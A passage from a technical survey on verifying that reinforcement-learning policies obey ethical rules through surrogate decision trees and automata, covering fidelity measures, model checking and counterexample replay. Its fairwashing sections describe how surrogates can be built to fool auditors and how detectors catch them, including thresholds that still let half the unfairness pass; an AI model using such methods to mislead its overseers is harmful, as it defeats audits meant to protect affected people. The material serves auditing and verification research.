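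This correction is fair to the copy but can hide a violation. Suppose the network goes with probability 2% at each occupied crossing, and the copy always waits. The copy matches all of the network's recorded decisions to wait and none of its decisions to go, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A second run of the network matches 98% of the decisions to wait and 2% of the decisions to go, which also averages 50%. The ratio of the two scores is therefore a perfect 1, although the network sometimes breaks the rule and the copy never does. For an ethical rule, it is better to compare the probabilities of going, which here are 2% for the network and 0% for the copy.

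Another common simplification is to compare the surrogate with the network's most likely action, which can poorly represent a network that samples its actions. In one of Garrido-Merchán's experiments with partly trained networks, a rule list's return exceeded the networks' by about 0.10 when they sampled their actions and by 0.57 when they always took the most likely one. The best possible return was 0.81.

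Dmitruka and Freivalds also report that the tree's action was among the network's three most likely 99.9% of the time, so the tree rarely chose an action that the network ranked low. This measure can be far too lenient for checking a rule. The delivery robot has only two actions, so any tree's choice would always be among its network's top two.

### Weighting disagreements by value

Agreement counts every disagreement equally, even if both actions are about as good. The alternative is to weight each disagreement by the reward it costs. One version averages

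V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s))

over the states, with V and Q as in VIPER's weights. The difference is the reward lost if the surrogate chooses one action and the network then takes over again.

Garrido-Merchán shows how much difference the weighting can make. If ε is the rate of disagreement on the states the network visits, the surrogate can lose at most

2Rε / (1 − γ)²

of the network's return. R is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and γ is the discount factor, by which each further step into the future counts less. In a puzzle with a key and a door, γ was 0.99 and ε about 0.05, so the bound came to roughly 990. The actual difference was 0.073.

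The bound is so loose because it treats every disagreement as the worst possible mistake. Garrido-Merchán instead calculated, for each disagreement, how much the reward changes if the network's action replaces the surrogate's once. Weighting these changes by how often the network visits each state gave a bound of 0.073, equal to the true difference. The calculation needs a complete model of the environment, which was available because the puzzle has only 16,944 reachable states.

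Like VIPER's weights, these weights don't reflect a rule that the reward leaves out. If driving past a pedestrian changes the robot's reward by 0.1 points, the 50 disagreements from the left lose an average of only 0.0005 points of reward per decision. Counting each violation as 1, instead of using the lost reward, would make the average measure compliance with the rule.

### Return and value functions

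The difference in return, J(π) − J(π̂), is the network's average total reward minus the surrogate's, each measured on its own runs. It includes the effects of compounding mistakes, which agreement on recorded states does not measure. But as the corridor example showed, two policies can earn almost the same reward while taking different actions.

Good agreement does not guarantee good performance either, even when errors do not compound. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict numbers rather than control a system. Some surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the data worse than simple linear models trained directly on it. These surrogates had missed the part of the network's behaviour that made it better than a linear model.

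Because return is an average over starting states, gains and losses can cancel out. If a surrogate earns 10 points more than the network from half of the starting states and 10 less from the rest, the difference in return is zero. Dahlin and colleagues therefore compare value functions, which give the expected reward from each starting state separately. They run both policies from the same m states and compute

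√( (1/m) Σ (V_π(s) − V_π̂(s))² ) / max |V_π̂(s)|

In the example, the value before division would be 10. The mountain car test used 400 starting states. The measure hardly changed with tree depth, and plain agreement predicted performance better. The measure also shares the main weakness of return, because it only reflects differences in reward.

### Agreement over whole runs

A stricter measure is the share of runs on which the surrogate and the network take the same action at every step. The robot's tree agrees with the network on 99.5% of decisions, but a trip has 20 crossings, each with a 5% chance of a pedestrian coming from the left. About 36% of trips (0.95²⁰) contain no such pedestrian, and the tree and the network differ at least once on the other 64%.

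This measure is particularly suited to automata, because an automaton's choice depends on its memory as well as the current observation. If its memory doesn't record that a recipient has withdrawn consent, it may still choose the same actions as the network for the next fifty steps, until a decision about a photo depends on that consent. Feeding the automaton and the network the same complete sequence of observations can reveal such errors.

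Once the surrogate and the network are running separately and have taken different actions, they face different situations, so a step-by-step comparison is no longer meaningful. One can still compare what happened in each run. In one simulated power-grid scenario, Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its permitted load. The simulator allows short overloads, so the run counts as a success, although it would violate a rule against overloads.

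### A tree that jerks the cart

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) give a clear example of a tree that is as successful as the network but behaves differently. Their network balances a pole on a cart and can apply any force between −3 and 3 units. Exact agreement is almost impossible with continuous actions, so they used the mean squared difference between the network's force and the tree's, along with R², which measures how much of the variation in the network's force the tree reproduces.

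The tree had at most seven levels. Like the network, it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, a perfect score. But the network made small, smooth corrections and held the pole almost upright, while the tree rapidly switched the direction of the force, so the pole swung between two angles. Al-Tamari and Kadour put these angles at about ±0.5 radians, which must be a mistake, because an episode ends at about ±0.21. They warn that the switching could wear out real hardware.

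A tree can output only as many different forces as it has leaves, so we should expect some jerkiness when a tree copies a smooth controller. If the delivery robot had to avoid braking sharply next to people, the tree might fail the check even though the network complies.

### Surrogates that behave better than the network

A surrogate can outperform its network, as the lunar-lander tree did, and so pass a check that the network would fail. The power-grid tree kept the grid running for three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, while the network did so in 37. If a rule required a success rate of at least 50%, the tree would probably pass and the network would probably fail. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) also reports a decision tree that outperformed its network.

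Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that their network, whose training had not fully converged, sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree extracted from it always takes the same action in the same state. The network also responded mainly to how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree responded mainly to how the grid was connected. The two could therefore diverge further if the grid had the same connections but an unusual load.

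### Fairwashing

Someone who wants a network to pass an ethical check can also produce such a surrogate on purpose. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as promoting the false impression that a machine-learning model respects some ethical values. In its scenario, a company has to explain its decisions to an auditor or to people suing it, and it presents a simple surrogate that agrees with the real model most of the time but is fairer.

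Their definition of fidelity is the one above, measured on the people who are suing. Unfairness is the difference in the rate of favourable decisions between two groups:

|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|

Here ŷ = 1 is a favourable decision, and s shows which group a person belongs to. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for short lists of rules that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

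A larger β makes the surrogate fairer but lowers its fidelity. The algorithm produces many candidates, and the company can choose the most convenient one.

Aïvodji and colleagues found a surrogate with 90.8% fidelity to a model that predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The surrogate's unfairness was 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the original model. On data about reoffending, where they compared racial groups, the surrogate had 74.8% fidelity and an unfairness of 0.080, compared with 0.17 for the original.

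High fidelity does little to prevent a surrogate from understating a gap between groups. Suppose a third of the people are women. Changing the decisions for 7.2% of the women is enough to reduce the gap by 7.2 percentage points, the reduction in the income example. Those changes make up 2.4% of all decisions, so a surrogate with a fidelity of 97.6% could produce the same reduction.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the test with four datasets, several kinds of original model, including neural networks, and four definitions of unfairness. Surrogates less than half as unfair as the original had a fidelity above 92% on income data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit defaults. The credit result is less striking because the original models had an unfairness of only 0.01 to 0.04. Fidelity was lowest on reoffending,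 where the original models' unfairness ranged from 0.14 to 0.31.

The surrogates' fidelity and unfairness stayed about the same on new people, so testing them this way rarely exposed them. Many also matched models they had not been built to copy. One had 95% fidelity to a neural network and between 93% and 95% fidelity to three other types of model.

These models are all classifiers, which make one decision per person. A policy makes a sequence of decisions, and a changed action alters the states that follow, so a manipulated surrogate may diverge from its network in ways that testing whole runs would reveal. But a policy also makes far more decisions that are irrelevant to the rule, which makes high overall fidelity easier to achieve. For example, the tree that waits for everyone removed all the network's deliberate violations by changing only 0.5% of its decisions.

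### Detecting fairwashing

The main reply is *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), by Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original attack. The paper first proves that honest surrogates also tend to look fairer than an unfair original. Let T be the share of the original's favourable decisions that the surrogate reproduces, and F the share of its unfavourable decisions that the surrogate makes favourable. If T and F are the same for both groups, the surrogate's gap is (T − F) times the original's. With T = 0.95 and F = 0.05, a gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.18 without any manipulation.

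A manipulated surrogate has to make different errors for different groups, for example by turning down more men and accepting more women than the original model does. The detector FRAUD-Detect computes the error rates for each group and measures the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It flags fairwashing when the distance exceeds a chosen threshold. The auditor needs the original model's recorded decisions and the ability to query the surrogate, but not access to the original model.

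On the reoffending data, halving the gap of trees that copied a random forest made the distance four times as large. The detector also limits a company that knows about it, but how much depends on the threshold. When the original had a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 still let the company present a surrogate with no gap, while at 0.1 the smallest gap it could reach undetected was 0.107. Even the stricter threshold therefore let the company hide half of the unfairness, although Shamsabadi and colleagues call the detector robust. A very low threshold would start to flag surrogates that were built honestly.

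Later detectors have had partial success too. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes a test for inconsistencies between two data sources. On the income data, the test detected 80% of manipulations made by random changes and 57% of those made by shifting scores. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a metric for a related problem, explanations that name the wrong feature as the most important. In a replicated attack, the metric always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) notes that a company can alter the audit data instead of the surrogate, and tests statistical methods for catching this. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes from earlier work that nobody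 can rule out fairwashing completely.

Comparing groups would help with the crossing robot. Agreement is 0% for pedestrians from the left and 100% for those from the right, too large a difference to be sampling error. But someone has to think of comparing left and right. A small second tree trained to predict where the surrogate and the network disagree would find the pattern if the recording includes the pedestrian's direction. Comparing groups does not help if the network fails to wait for one pedestrian in ten, regardless of who they are, and the tree waits for all of them. Only counting the violations that the surrogate leaves out would reveal this.

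### A reporting checklist

A fidelity figure for an ethical rule should come with the following information:

- How many states the test used, and whether they came from the network's runs, the surrogate's runs or a deliberate search for difficult cases. Ideally there is a figure for each.
- What a surrogate that always takes the most common action would score on the same states.
- Whether the network samples its actions, and if so, how often it takes each action in rule-relevant states.
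- For each rule, the number of rule-relevant states and the agreement on them, with a margin of error.
- How often the network breaks the rule where the surrogate keeps it, and how often the reverse happens.
- Agreement for each group of people whom the rule protects.
- How often each of the two breaks the rule over whole runs from the same starting states.
- Who selected the surrogate and the test states, and how many other surrogates they rejected.

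## Checking the surrogate against a model of its environment

A surrogate determines which action follows from each input, so some properties can be checked from the surrogate alone. For example, the delivery robot's tree never outputs "go" within one metre of a crossing when the pedestrian score is above 0.5, and this can be read directly from the tree. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues checked another such property, how far the input can change before the tree's action does. They could not check whether the tree ever loses, because that depends on where the ball goes between decisions. The tree does not describe this, and they had no model of the game's dynamics.

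The crossing rule also needs an environment model, which supplies the pedestrians and the sensor's errors.

### The crossing robot's Markov chain

At each crossing, there are three possibilities:

| Situation | Probability | Tree's action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing clear | 0.9 | go | robot reaches the next crossing |
| Pedestrian, sensor reports them | 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999 | wait until clear, then go | robot reaches the next crossing |
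| Pedestrian, sensor misses them | 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 | go | violation |

The environment model supplies the situations and probabilities, and the tree supplies the actions. Together they define the robot's induced Markov chain, in which the first two rows have a combined probability of 0.9999.

Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can read this chain as a short program. Each command in the PRISM language has a condition and a list of possible updates with their probabilities (Gross, *COOL-MC*, 2026). An apostrophe marks the new value of a variable.

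```
dtmc
module trip
  crossing : [1..21] init 1;
  violation : bool init false;
  [] crossing<=20 & !violation ->
       0.9999:(crossing'=crossing+1) + 0.0001:(violation'=true);
  [] crossing=21 | violation -> true;
endmodule
```

The last command keeps the chain in its current state once the trip is over or the robot has broken the rule. The query `P=? [ F violation ]` returns the probability of a violation, 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or about 0.2%, so the tree passes the 1% rule. The query needs no horizon because every trip ends after 20 crossings.

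This result depends on both the tree and the environment model. With a tree that never waits, the second row of the table also leads to a violation, and the figure rises to 88%. With the original tree on a route where half the crossings are occupied, the figure rises to 0.995%, just below the limit.

If the surrogate is an automaton, the environment model also has to produce the events that the automaton's memory is meant to track. If no recipient in the model withdraws consent, the checker never tests the automaton's response to a withdrawal, so the photo rule can pass even if that response is wrong.

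### Logical solving

One way to check the surrogate is to write a formula that describes a run ending in a violation. If a solver such as Z3 shows that no values satisfy the formula, no such run exists.

Bastani and colleagues did this for their toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. A state consists of the ball's position and velocity (two numbers each) and the paddle's position (one number). The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree's action is constant within each leaf, so the state space divides into regions in which the next state is a linear function of the current one. A run can therefore be expressed as linear inequalities, which Z3 can solve even though there are infinitely many starting positions.

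A formula about a fixed number of steps can't directly express "the tree never loses", because that property has no time limit. Bastani and colleagues instead proved that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to travel down and back up. Each return counts as a new start, so this invariant implies that the tree never loses. Each check took just under five seconds for a tree with 31 nodes. The proof succeeded only after they fixed a case in which the paddle missed the ball.

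They had no such invariant for the cart-pole task, where the tree had to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right. They proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps if all four numbers in the state start within 0.05 of zero. Z3 needed 1.5 seconds. The proof uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion, which is good while the pole is nearly upright. They didn't bound the error, so strictly speaking the proof applies only to the approximation.

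The formula grows with the horizon because it includes a copy of the policy for every step, so the robot's trip of 200 decisions needs 200 copies of the tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes an alternative, which is to work through the run a few steps at a time and keep track of every state the system could be in.

### Pushing sets of states forward

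Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing and the sensor reports them throughout. The robot starts between 0.8 and 1.4 metres away and moves 0.5 metres in each step unless it waits. The tree's test at one metre splits this range in two. The robot waits if it is between 0.8 and 1.0 metres away, and if it is between 1.0 and 1.4 metres away, it goes and ends up 0.5 to 0.9 metres away. After one step, it is therefore between 0.5 and 1.0 metres from the crossing, where the tree always outputs "wait". Another step adds no new positions, so the robot will not enter, however long the pedestrian takes. If it moved 1.2 metres per step, it would reach the crossing from part of the second range, and the check would fail.

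König and colleagues built a verifier that does this with boxes, which hold a range for each number in the state. Cutting a box along the tree's splits is exact, because each split compares a single number with a cut-off. Moving a box forward can add states that no real run would produce, because the box doesn't record which values occur together. If the fast robots all end up far from the crossing and the slow ones close to it, the new box also includes fast robots close to the crossing. These errors only ever make a box too large, so a verdict of "safe" is a proof, but "unsafe" can be a false alarm.

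On the cart-pole task, the median extra width per step was at most 0.02% of the box's width. Even this small excess mattered over many steps, because a box that slightly overlaps a neighbouring leaf produces an extra piece with a different action. When König and colleagues split the part of the starting region that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes, the proof reached further in 16 of 21 cases.

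The number of pieces can also grow quickly. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, note that a tree with ℓ leaves can cut every set into ℓ pieces at every step, giving up to ℓᵏ pieces after k steps. With three leaves and 200 steps, that is more than 10⁹⁵. There are usually far fewer because most sets fall within one or two leaves. König and colleagues also reduce the number by discarding any box that lies inside another box with the same action. Schilling and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide safety over unlimited time for every tree, even with very simple dynamics.

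Individual trees can still be easy to check. Schilling and colleagues proved that a five-node tree distilled from a network keeps the pole balanced forever. Their method reached a point where further steps added no new states, as in the crossing example.

If the state consists of whole numbers within fixed limits, the sets of reachable states can be exact. Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, store them as binary decision diagrams, a compact way to represent large sets, and search until they find an unsafe state or no new states appear. Their policies add up the scores of several trees. On the standard benchmarks, this search was faster and verified more policies than an earlier method that groups states by a few true-or-false statements.

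These methods answer whether a violation is possible, not how likely it is, so they cannot check the crossing robot's 1% limit.

### Computing probabilities for a team of drones

The most complete probabilistic example is *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, by Farooq and Iqbal. In their study, three to seven drones have up to 200 steps to find three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Trained networks choose each drone's moves and the messages it sends to nearby drones.

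Trees that used only the drones' raw observations, 14 numbers each, agreed with the networks on 78.2% of held-out states. Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range. With these features, fidelity for five drones reached 97.9%. The trees had about 1,800 internal nodes each.

A program then translated the trees into PRISM. Each feature in a tree had to be computable from the PRISM model's variables using only whole numbers. For example, the test "distance at most 3.5" became "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid. Features that depend on the past, such as the variety of recent moves, required extra variables that store the last five actions.

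At each leaf of a tree, the PRISM model takes the tree's action with a probability equal to the leaf's purity, which is the share of held-out states at that leaf in which the network took the same action. Otherwise it takes a different action at random. The average purity was 0.94. Setting every purity to 1, so that the model always followed the trees, lowered the computed collision probability from 0.3% to 0.25%.

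This could be useful for an ethical rule. In the earlier example, the network drove on whenever a pedestrian came from the left, but the tree waited for everyone. If occupied crossings have their own leaf, its purity is 50%, so the model would enter half of them and break the rule on about 64% of trips, as the network does. This works less well if the leaf also covers other situations. With another 900 states in which the network waits, the leaf's purity would be 95%, and the computed share of trips that break the rule would fall to about 10%.

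A joint model of all the drones grows exponentially with their number, so Farooq and Iqbal checked two drones at a time. The probability of any collision is at most the sum of the probabilities for each pair. There are 10 pairs for five drones and 21 for seven. The variables for one pair have about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ combinations, but only about 160,000 are reachable. For three drones, where a joint check was still feasible, it gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% for the sum over pairs, so checking pairs lost little accuracy. The whole procedure took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and almost four hours for seven.

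Of the 18 properties, 16 held for five drones, including all five safety properties:

| Property | Required probability | Computed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% |
| A drone violates the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% |
| Drones always keep the minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% |
| Drones get stuck in a deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% |
| All drones stay connected | at least 90% | 94.3% |
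| Drones capture all targets within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% (fails) |
| Drones take on different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% (fails) |

None of the 18 is an ethical rule. The closest requires the drones to share the work evenly, which doesn't protect anyone. But the PCTL formula for collisions has the same form as the crossing rule, so the same procedure could check the crossing rule if the model included pedestrians. Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the original networks to see whether the results carried over.

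### Errors in the environment model

Most verification methods work on a simplified version of the policy and its environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that interpreting the guarantee requires knowing what the simplification preserves.

The checker can miss dangerous behavior if the tree uses a feature that the model lacks. Suppose the robot's tree ignores pedestrians when the battery is below 10%, and the environment model has no battery. Somebody has to fill in a battery value to run the tree, and if they choose "full", the checker never reaches the branch that ignores pedestrians. Farooq and Iqbal's translator guards against this by rejecting any test in the tree that it cannot compute from the model's variables, and it rejected none in their experiments.

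Rounding can also remove a distinction the tree depends on. If the model stores distances in whole metres, 0.6 and 1.4 metres both become 1, even though the robot's tree treats them differently. König and colleagues' verifier avoids a subtler version of this problem by rounding the edges of every box outwards, so that small numerical errors cannot make an unsafe tree pass.

The model must also represent time carefully. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor that is inside its safety corridor whenever the checker examines it but briefly leaves in between. The crossing robot's chain has a related weakness, because it assumes one sensor reading per pedestrian. Suppose instead that a pedestrian takes ten seconds to cross, and the robot checks its sensor every second, with an independent 0.001 chance of missing them each time. The chance of entering an occupied crossing is then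 about 0.001 per crossing instead of 0.0001. The robot would break the rule on about 2% of trips and fail the check, even though its tree and sensor are unchanged.

The results also depend on the starting states. The drones' collision probability is an average over random starting positions, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that it does not cover other arrangements, such as drones that start in a cluster. An average can also hide a group of very dangerous runs. Suppose the robot's sensor misses one pedestrian in ten in fog and none otherwise, and 1% of trips take place in fog. The overall miss rate is still 0.001, and the robot breaks the rule on only 0.18% of all trips, but on 18% of foggy trips. Checking the rule separately for each starting condition would reveal this.

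Many of the model's probabilities are estimates. If the robot's miss rate of 0.001 comes from one miss in 1,000 tests, a 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.0056. At that rate, the robot would break the rule on 1.1% of trips, which is over the limit. With ten misses in 10,000 tests, the interval would extend to about 0.0018, and the robot would break the rule on 0.4% of trips, which is within the limit. Gross's bridge-maintenance study, which checks a trained network without a surrogate, computed a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over 20 years. Gross advises caution about the absolute figures because the deterioration rates were invented.

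Other agents are particularly hard to model. When Farooq and Iqbal checked a pair of drones, they represented the other drones by how often those drones moved in various ways during 1,000 simulated runs. For seven drones, they considered a worst case in which each of the 21 pairwise estimates is off by 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points in total. They write that the collision probability would still be well below the 1% limit, but adding 1.68 points to the computed 0.41% gives 2.09%. The same calculation for five drones gives 1.1%, which is also above the limit. Their worst-case calculation therefore does not support the claim that the drones would pass, although the real error is probably much smaller, because halving the data changed the overall collision figure by 0.08 points.

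A better approach is to include the uncertainty in the check. Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing each estimated probability with an interval and computing the worst result that the intervals allow. They expect this to raise the collision figure for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) instead accounts for uncertainty in proofs that a system eventually reaches a goal. Such a proof assigns a number to each state and shows that this number is expected to fall by some margin at every step. The proof also holds for the real system if errors in the estimated probabilities can change the expected fall only by less than that margin.

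Where no good estimates exist, the model can allow every outcome that might occur. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* for the distance sensors of a small wheeled robot, whose physics was too complicated to model exactly. If a policy is safe in their model, it is safe in the real environment, but a violation in the model may be impossible in reality. This approach would be too cautious for the crossing robot, because if the sensor may miss anyone at any time, every tree that ever lets the robot cross can violate the rule.

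### A horizon that is too short

A correct model can still give a misleading result if the check ends too early. In the standard cart-pole task, the ten steps that Bastani and colleagues verified last only 0.2 seconds. König and colleagues tested whether trees that pass such a short check also pass a longer one. They used the three VIPER trees described earlier and three trees trained directly on the reward, all with nearly perfect scores. All six passed a ten-step check, but none passed a 200-step check, and for one tree the proof reached only step 27.

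Some of these results could be false alarms or reflect a lack of memory, so König and colleagues also looked for actual failures. They found some in two of the six trees, including the one that failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. Such failures were common among VIPER trees, occurring before step 200 in 20 of the 21 that they extracted with leaf limits from 2 to 128.

The verifier could check far more than ten steps, but on the cart-pole task it often ran out of memory before step 200, even on a powerful graphics processor. When that happens, the reported result should include the number of steps the proof covers, because the later steps are unverified.

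The horizon should cover every point at which the agent could break the ethical rule. If all 20 of the delivery robot's crossings were in the second half of its route, a check of the first 100 decisions would give a violation probability of zero, even for a tree that never waits.

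## What to do when the check finds a violation

A failed check is in one respect more useful than a passed one, because the result can be tested directly on the original network. The model checker returns a counterexample, and if the network also breaks the rule on it, the violation is real however poorly the surrogate copies the network. When the surrogate passes, somebody still has to show that the network behaves the same way. *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a method with the same asymmetry. Any violation it finds is certain, but finding none only puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

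### Replaying the counterexample

Suppose the check on the delivery robot's tree returns a run in which the robot drives onto crossing 7 although the sensor reports a pedestrian. To replay it, one starts the network in the same state, gives it the same pedestrians and sensor readings, and records what it does. There are three main outcomes:

- The network also drives on, and the run could really happen. The fault is real, and the network needs repair.
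- The network waits. The counterexample is spurious, and the surrogate needs refining. One adds the state to the training data with the network's action as its label, extracts a new surrogate and repeats the check.
- The network also drives on, but the run could not really happen. Perhaps the environment model lets a pedestrian appear in the middle of the crossing from one step to the next. The model is then too loose, and one could tighten it by making pedestrians walk on from the kerb. Such a change needs evidence about real pedestrians, because one can get rid of almost any violation by declaring it impossible.

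Replaying a violation on a network with memory requires the whole sequence of observations, not just the last one. A network that samples its actions might wait on the first replay and go on the fiftieth, so it is better to check the probability it gives to each action. The network may also diverge from the recorded run before it ends. If the tree reaches the crossing at full speed because it braked late, one can still test what the network does in that state, but if it chooses "go", this is a fault only if the network can reach that state by itself.

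No single run can violate a rule with a probability limit, so the counterexample is a set of runs or states that together push the probability over the limit. For the tree that never waits and breaks the rule on 88% of trips, these are the states in which a crossing is occupied and the sensor reports somebody. One can replace the tree's actions in those states with the network's and check again. If the network waits in all of them, the violation rate falls to 0.2% and the counterexample was spurious. If the network fails to wait for one pedestrian in ten, the rate is still about 18%, and the network very probably breaks the limit too.

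Some verifiers return a region of states, and part of that region may be a false alarm caused by the verifier's approximations. König and colleagues measured how often this happens for trees that control the mountain car, which had to reach the top within 200 steps. Their verifier could not prove success for 2,737 starting regions. They simulated 1,024 runs from each, and in 98.6% of the regions at least one run missed the goal, so at most 39 regions were false alarms. The same sampling would work for a network instead of a tree.

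### The paddle that missed the ball

The toy Pong experiment of Bastani and colleagues gives an example of a spurious counterexample. Their network kept the ball in play for the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 test games, and the 31-node tree they extracted also played perfectly. The solver Z3 nevertheless found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

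Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample by hand and found two repairs. The tree took a clearly bad action in one region of the state space, so the first repair added a node at the top that selects a safer action there. The second lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9, on a screen 30 units wide. They repeated the verification for each repair and proved that the controller never loses.

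The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues say in a footnote that they have "no way of knowing" whether it has others. They showed only that the network handles one situation that the tree got wrong.

Both repairs make sense for a tree that will play the game itself, but not for one meant to provide information about the network. In that case, the new node should select whatever the network does in that region, whether or not it is safe. Lengthening the paddle changes the game itself, while tightening a loose environment model changes only the game's description. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be fitting a better sensor, which may be a good idea, but the check would then apply only to robots with that sensor.

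### Letting the rule guide the extraction

Bastani and colleagues extracted a complete tree before checking it, whereas Khmelnitsky and colleagues check each intermediate version of the surrogate as soon as they have built it. They call this approach property-directed verification, and it applies to recurrent networks that accept or reject sequences. The rule is an automaton that accepts only the permitted sequences, and the network violates the rule if it accepts a forbidden one.

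1. L\*, the query-based learning algorithm, asks the network about a number of words and proposes a hypothesis automaton.

2. A model checker looks for a word that the hypothesis accepts and the rule forbids.

3. If there is one, the algorithm replays it on the network. If the network accepts it too, the algorithm reports a real mistake and stops. If the network rejects it, the counterexample is spurious, and L\* uses it to improve the hypothesis.

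4. If the model checker finds no such word, the algorithm compares the network with the hypothesis on random words. If the network accepts a word that the hypothesis rejects, L\* uses this word to improve the hypothesis, and the loop starts again. If no such word turns up, the algorithm reports that the network satisfies the rule.

The positive verdict is statistical. If the hypothesis accepts no forbidden word, it disagrees with the network on every forbidden word the network accepts. If random testing shows that the two rarely disagree, the network must accept forbidden words at least as rarely, but only among words drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

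The photo rule illustrates the loop. The events are `c` (the recipient consents), `w` (the recipient withdraws consent) and `a` (the robot takes a photo). Suppose a network has learned to require consent but ignores withdrawals. The first hypothesis has two states and forbids all photos. It breaks no rule, so the algorithm tests random words and soon finds `ca`, which the network accepts. The next hypothesis has three states, and in the state "consent given" a withdrawal changes nothing. The model checker returns `cwa`. The network accepts this word too, so the network does break the rule and the algorithm stops, even if the three-state automaton is inaccurate for longer sequences.

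*Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the paper, compares this loop with two simpler methods, one that only tests random words and one that extracts an automaton first and checks it afterwards. The comparison used 30 networks trained on random automata, with 138 rules in total and a limit of ten minutes per rule.

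| | Random words only | Extract first, check afterwards | Property-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for which it found a mistake | 122 | 30 | 109 |
| Average time | 92 s | 444 s | 21 s |
| Average length of the counterexample | 111 | 7 | 11 |
| Average queries to the network | 286,063 | 3,701,916 | 28,318 |

The loop was far better than extracting first. Its final automata averaged 26 states, compared with 319, so much of the detail in the larger automata was unnecessary for finding mistakes. Testing on random words found mistakes for 13 more rules than the loop did, but its counterexamples were ten times as long, which makes it harder to see what went wrong. Mistakes were also common in these networks, which had to reach only 95% accuracy in training. Random testing would probably do worse on a network that breaks a rule only after an unusual sequence of events.

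The results depend heavily on how the algorithm chooses words in step 4. In a separate comparison with a five-minute limit, the loop found mistakes for 109 rules when it generated words from the current hypothesis, for 94 when it drew them at random, and for only 30 when it searched for the words the network was least certain about. The network's uncertainty about a word is evidently a poor sign that it breaks the rule.

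In another experiment, the networks had to recognise chains of contact between people, as a contact-tracing system might, using data from places such as schools, hospitals and offices. This is closer to an ethical application than most work in this area, because a mistake could mean warning people who are safe or overlooking somebody at risk. The rule was that a chain may link only people who had met. All seven networks broke it, despite an average accuracy of 99% on test data. The property-directed loop took 0.41 seconds on average to find a violation, and each of its counterexamples consisted of two people who had never met. Random testing was about as fast, but its counterexamples averaged 13 people, and one had 71. Extracting an automaton before checking took almost 11 minutes.

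These networks are all classifiers. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call the extension to Moore machines, which policies need, straightforward, but leave it to future work.

### From one counterexample to a family

A single counterexample may be an isolated case. An automaton can help show whether it belongs to a pattern, because long runs must revisit states. If part of a counterexample forms a loop, the automaton predicts that the network will make the same mistake however many times the loop repeats.

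In one experiment, the counterexample was `abcee`, and the letters `abce` formed a loop in the hypothesis. Khmelnitsky and colleagues made 100 words by repeating the loop from 1 to 100 times before the final `e`, and the network wrongly accepted all of them.

They then automated the search with a program that combines the hypothesis with the rule's automaton, follows the counterexample and looks for loops at each state along the way. It inserts each loop between 1 and 100 times and tests the resulting words on the network. If more than 20 of them are mistakes, the program reports a "faulty flow". It found one for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

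In the photo example, further withdrawals after `cw` form a loop in the automaton, so the program would test `cwwa`, `cwwwa` and so on. If the network accepts them all, it ignores repeated withdrawals as well as single ones. Developers learn more about what to fix from this than from `cwa` alone. The automaton only supplies candidate sequences, and replaying them on the network shows whether it really has the fault. Even a hundred replays that reproduce the fault don't prove that it occurs for every number of withdrawals.

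### More memory or more training

When a finite-state controller fails a check, it may have too little memory to copy the network well, or the network may not have learned what to do. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) distinguishes between these explanations by measuring how random the controller's decisions are.

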